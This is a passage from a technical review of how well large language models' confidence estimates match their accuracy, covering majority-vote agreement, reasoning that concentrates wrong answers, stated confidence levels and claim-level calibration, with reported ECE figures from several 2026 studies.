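The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but it was no more accurate than the mini version. Its ECE equals its average agreement minus its accuracy, so all of the error is overconfidence. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found an ECE of 41% for GPT-4.1. These are post-trained models, so the result is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding.

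Reasoning lowered the mini version's ECE by making the majority answer more accurate while agreement stayed almost the same. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons but usually worsened a score based on output probability. These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning worsens the calibration of base models. If reasoning raises the majority answer's accuracy more than it raises agreement, it makes a calibrated model underconfident and brings an overconfident one closer to calibration.

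### When wrong answers agree

Voting works only if wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. The network stays the same, so the comparison avoids differences in training. For each problem, Althoubi drew eight answers and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide:

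$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of them that give answer a. If three of four wrong answers are 12 and the other is 15, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5.

With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition math problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. C also rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi used only problems that had at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning, so the increase wasn't just because reasoning left a harder set of problems unsolved.

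So when a reasoning model is wrong, its answers are more likely to agree, which favors overconfidence. But it is also wrong less often, which works against overconfidence. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. C alone therefore doesn't show whether reasoning improves calibration.

Token probabilities were an unreliable substitute for agreement. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher log probabilities were more often correct with reasoning off but less often correct with reasoning on. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more confident answers extra weight in the vote. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, after correcting for the number of tests. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of the signal in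 token confidence during reasoning comes from chain length, because shorter chains are more often correct.

Training on rewards for correct answers can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised the average confidence of Qwen3 8B on competition math from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an additional reward based on groups of sampled answers. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others in their group and wrong answers for disagreeing. The paper reports better calibration and a better separation of right from wrong answers. This reward directly targets the problem Althoubi measured, because it discourages wrong answers from matching each other.

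### Asking the model for its confidence

Sampling 50 responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often ask a model to rate its answer instead. In their June 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared three ways of asking. They used the probability of the token "true", as described earlier, and also asked for a percentage and for a phrase such as "somewhat high". For each method, they compared answers placed in the assistant's turn with the same answers in the user's turn.

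| How the model states its confidence | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 10 points |
| Percentage | 18 points | 18 points |
| Phrase | 27 points | 26 points |

The effect therefore doesn't depend on reading token probabilities. However, the test covered all four options of each question, most of which the models hadn't chosen. The experiment shows that models rate an answer more highly when the conversation attributes it to them, which may differ from overconfidence in answers they chose.

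Stated percentages were poorly calibrated even apart from this effect. With the answer in the assistant's turn, the six post-trained models had an average ECE of 61%. A quarter of the proposed answers were right, so if the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 86%. Müller and colleagues also found that models mostly stated high confidence and used only a few different values. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "true" on 50 GPQA questions and found that none was clearly best.

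### Answers that are partly right

All of these methods give one confidence to the whole answer, but a long response can contain both true and false statements. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) therefore split each response into short claims. They score each claim by how often it appears in other sampled responses, by a separate check of the claim, or by a mixture of the two. They then correct the scores with temperature or Platt scaling.

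On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.6% with this claim-level method and 9.0% with its ordinary response-level score. But Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 20.0% with the claim-level method and 4.6% with the ordinary score, and Mistral 7B also did worse with the claim-level method. These results contradict Abbasli and colleagues' description of improvements for every model. Since one score concerns claims and the other whole responses, the comparisons don't isolate the quality of the confidence estimates.

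The method was badly calibrated for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of 41.2%, compared with 11.8% for temperature scaling of the response-level score. GPT-4o confidently repeated false claims that the questions invited. A method in which another model cross-examines the answer to find contradictions had an ECE of 11.2%. Cross-examination can expose errors that recur when the model is sampled repeatedly.
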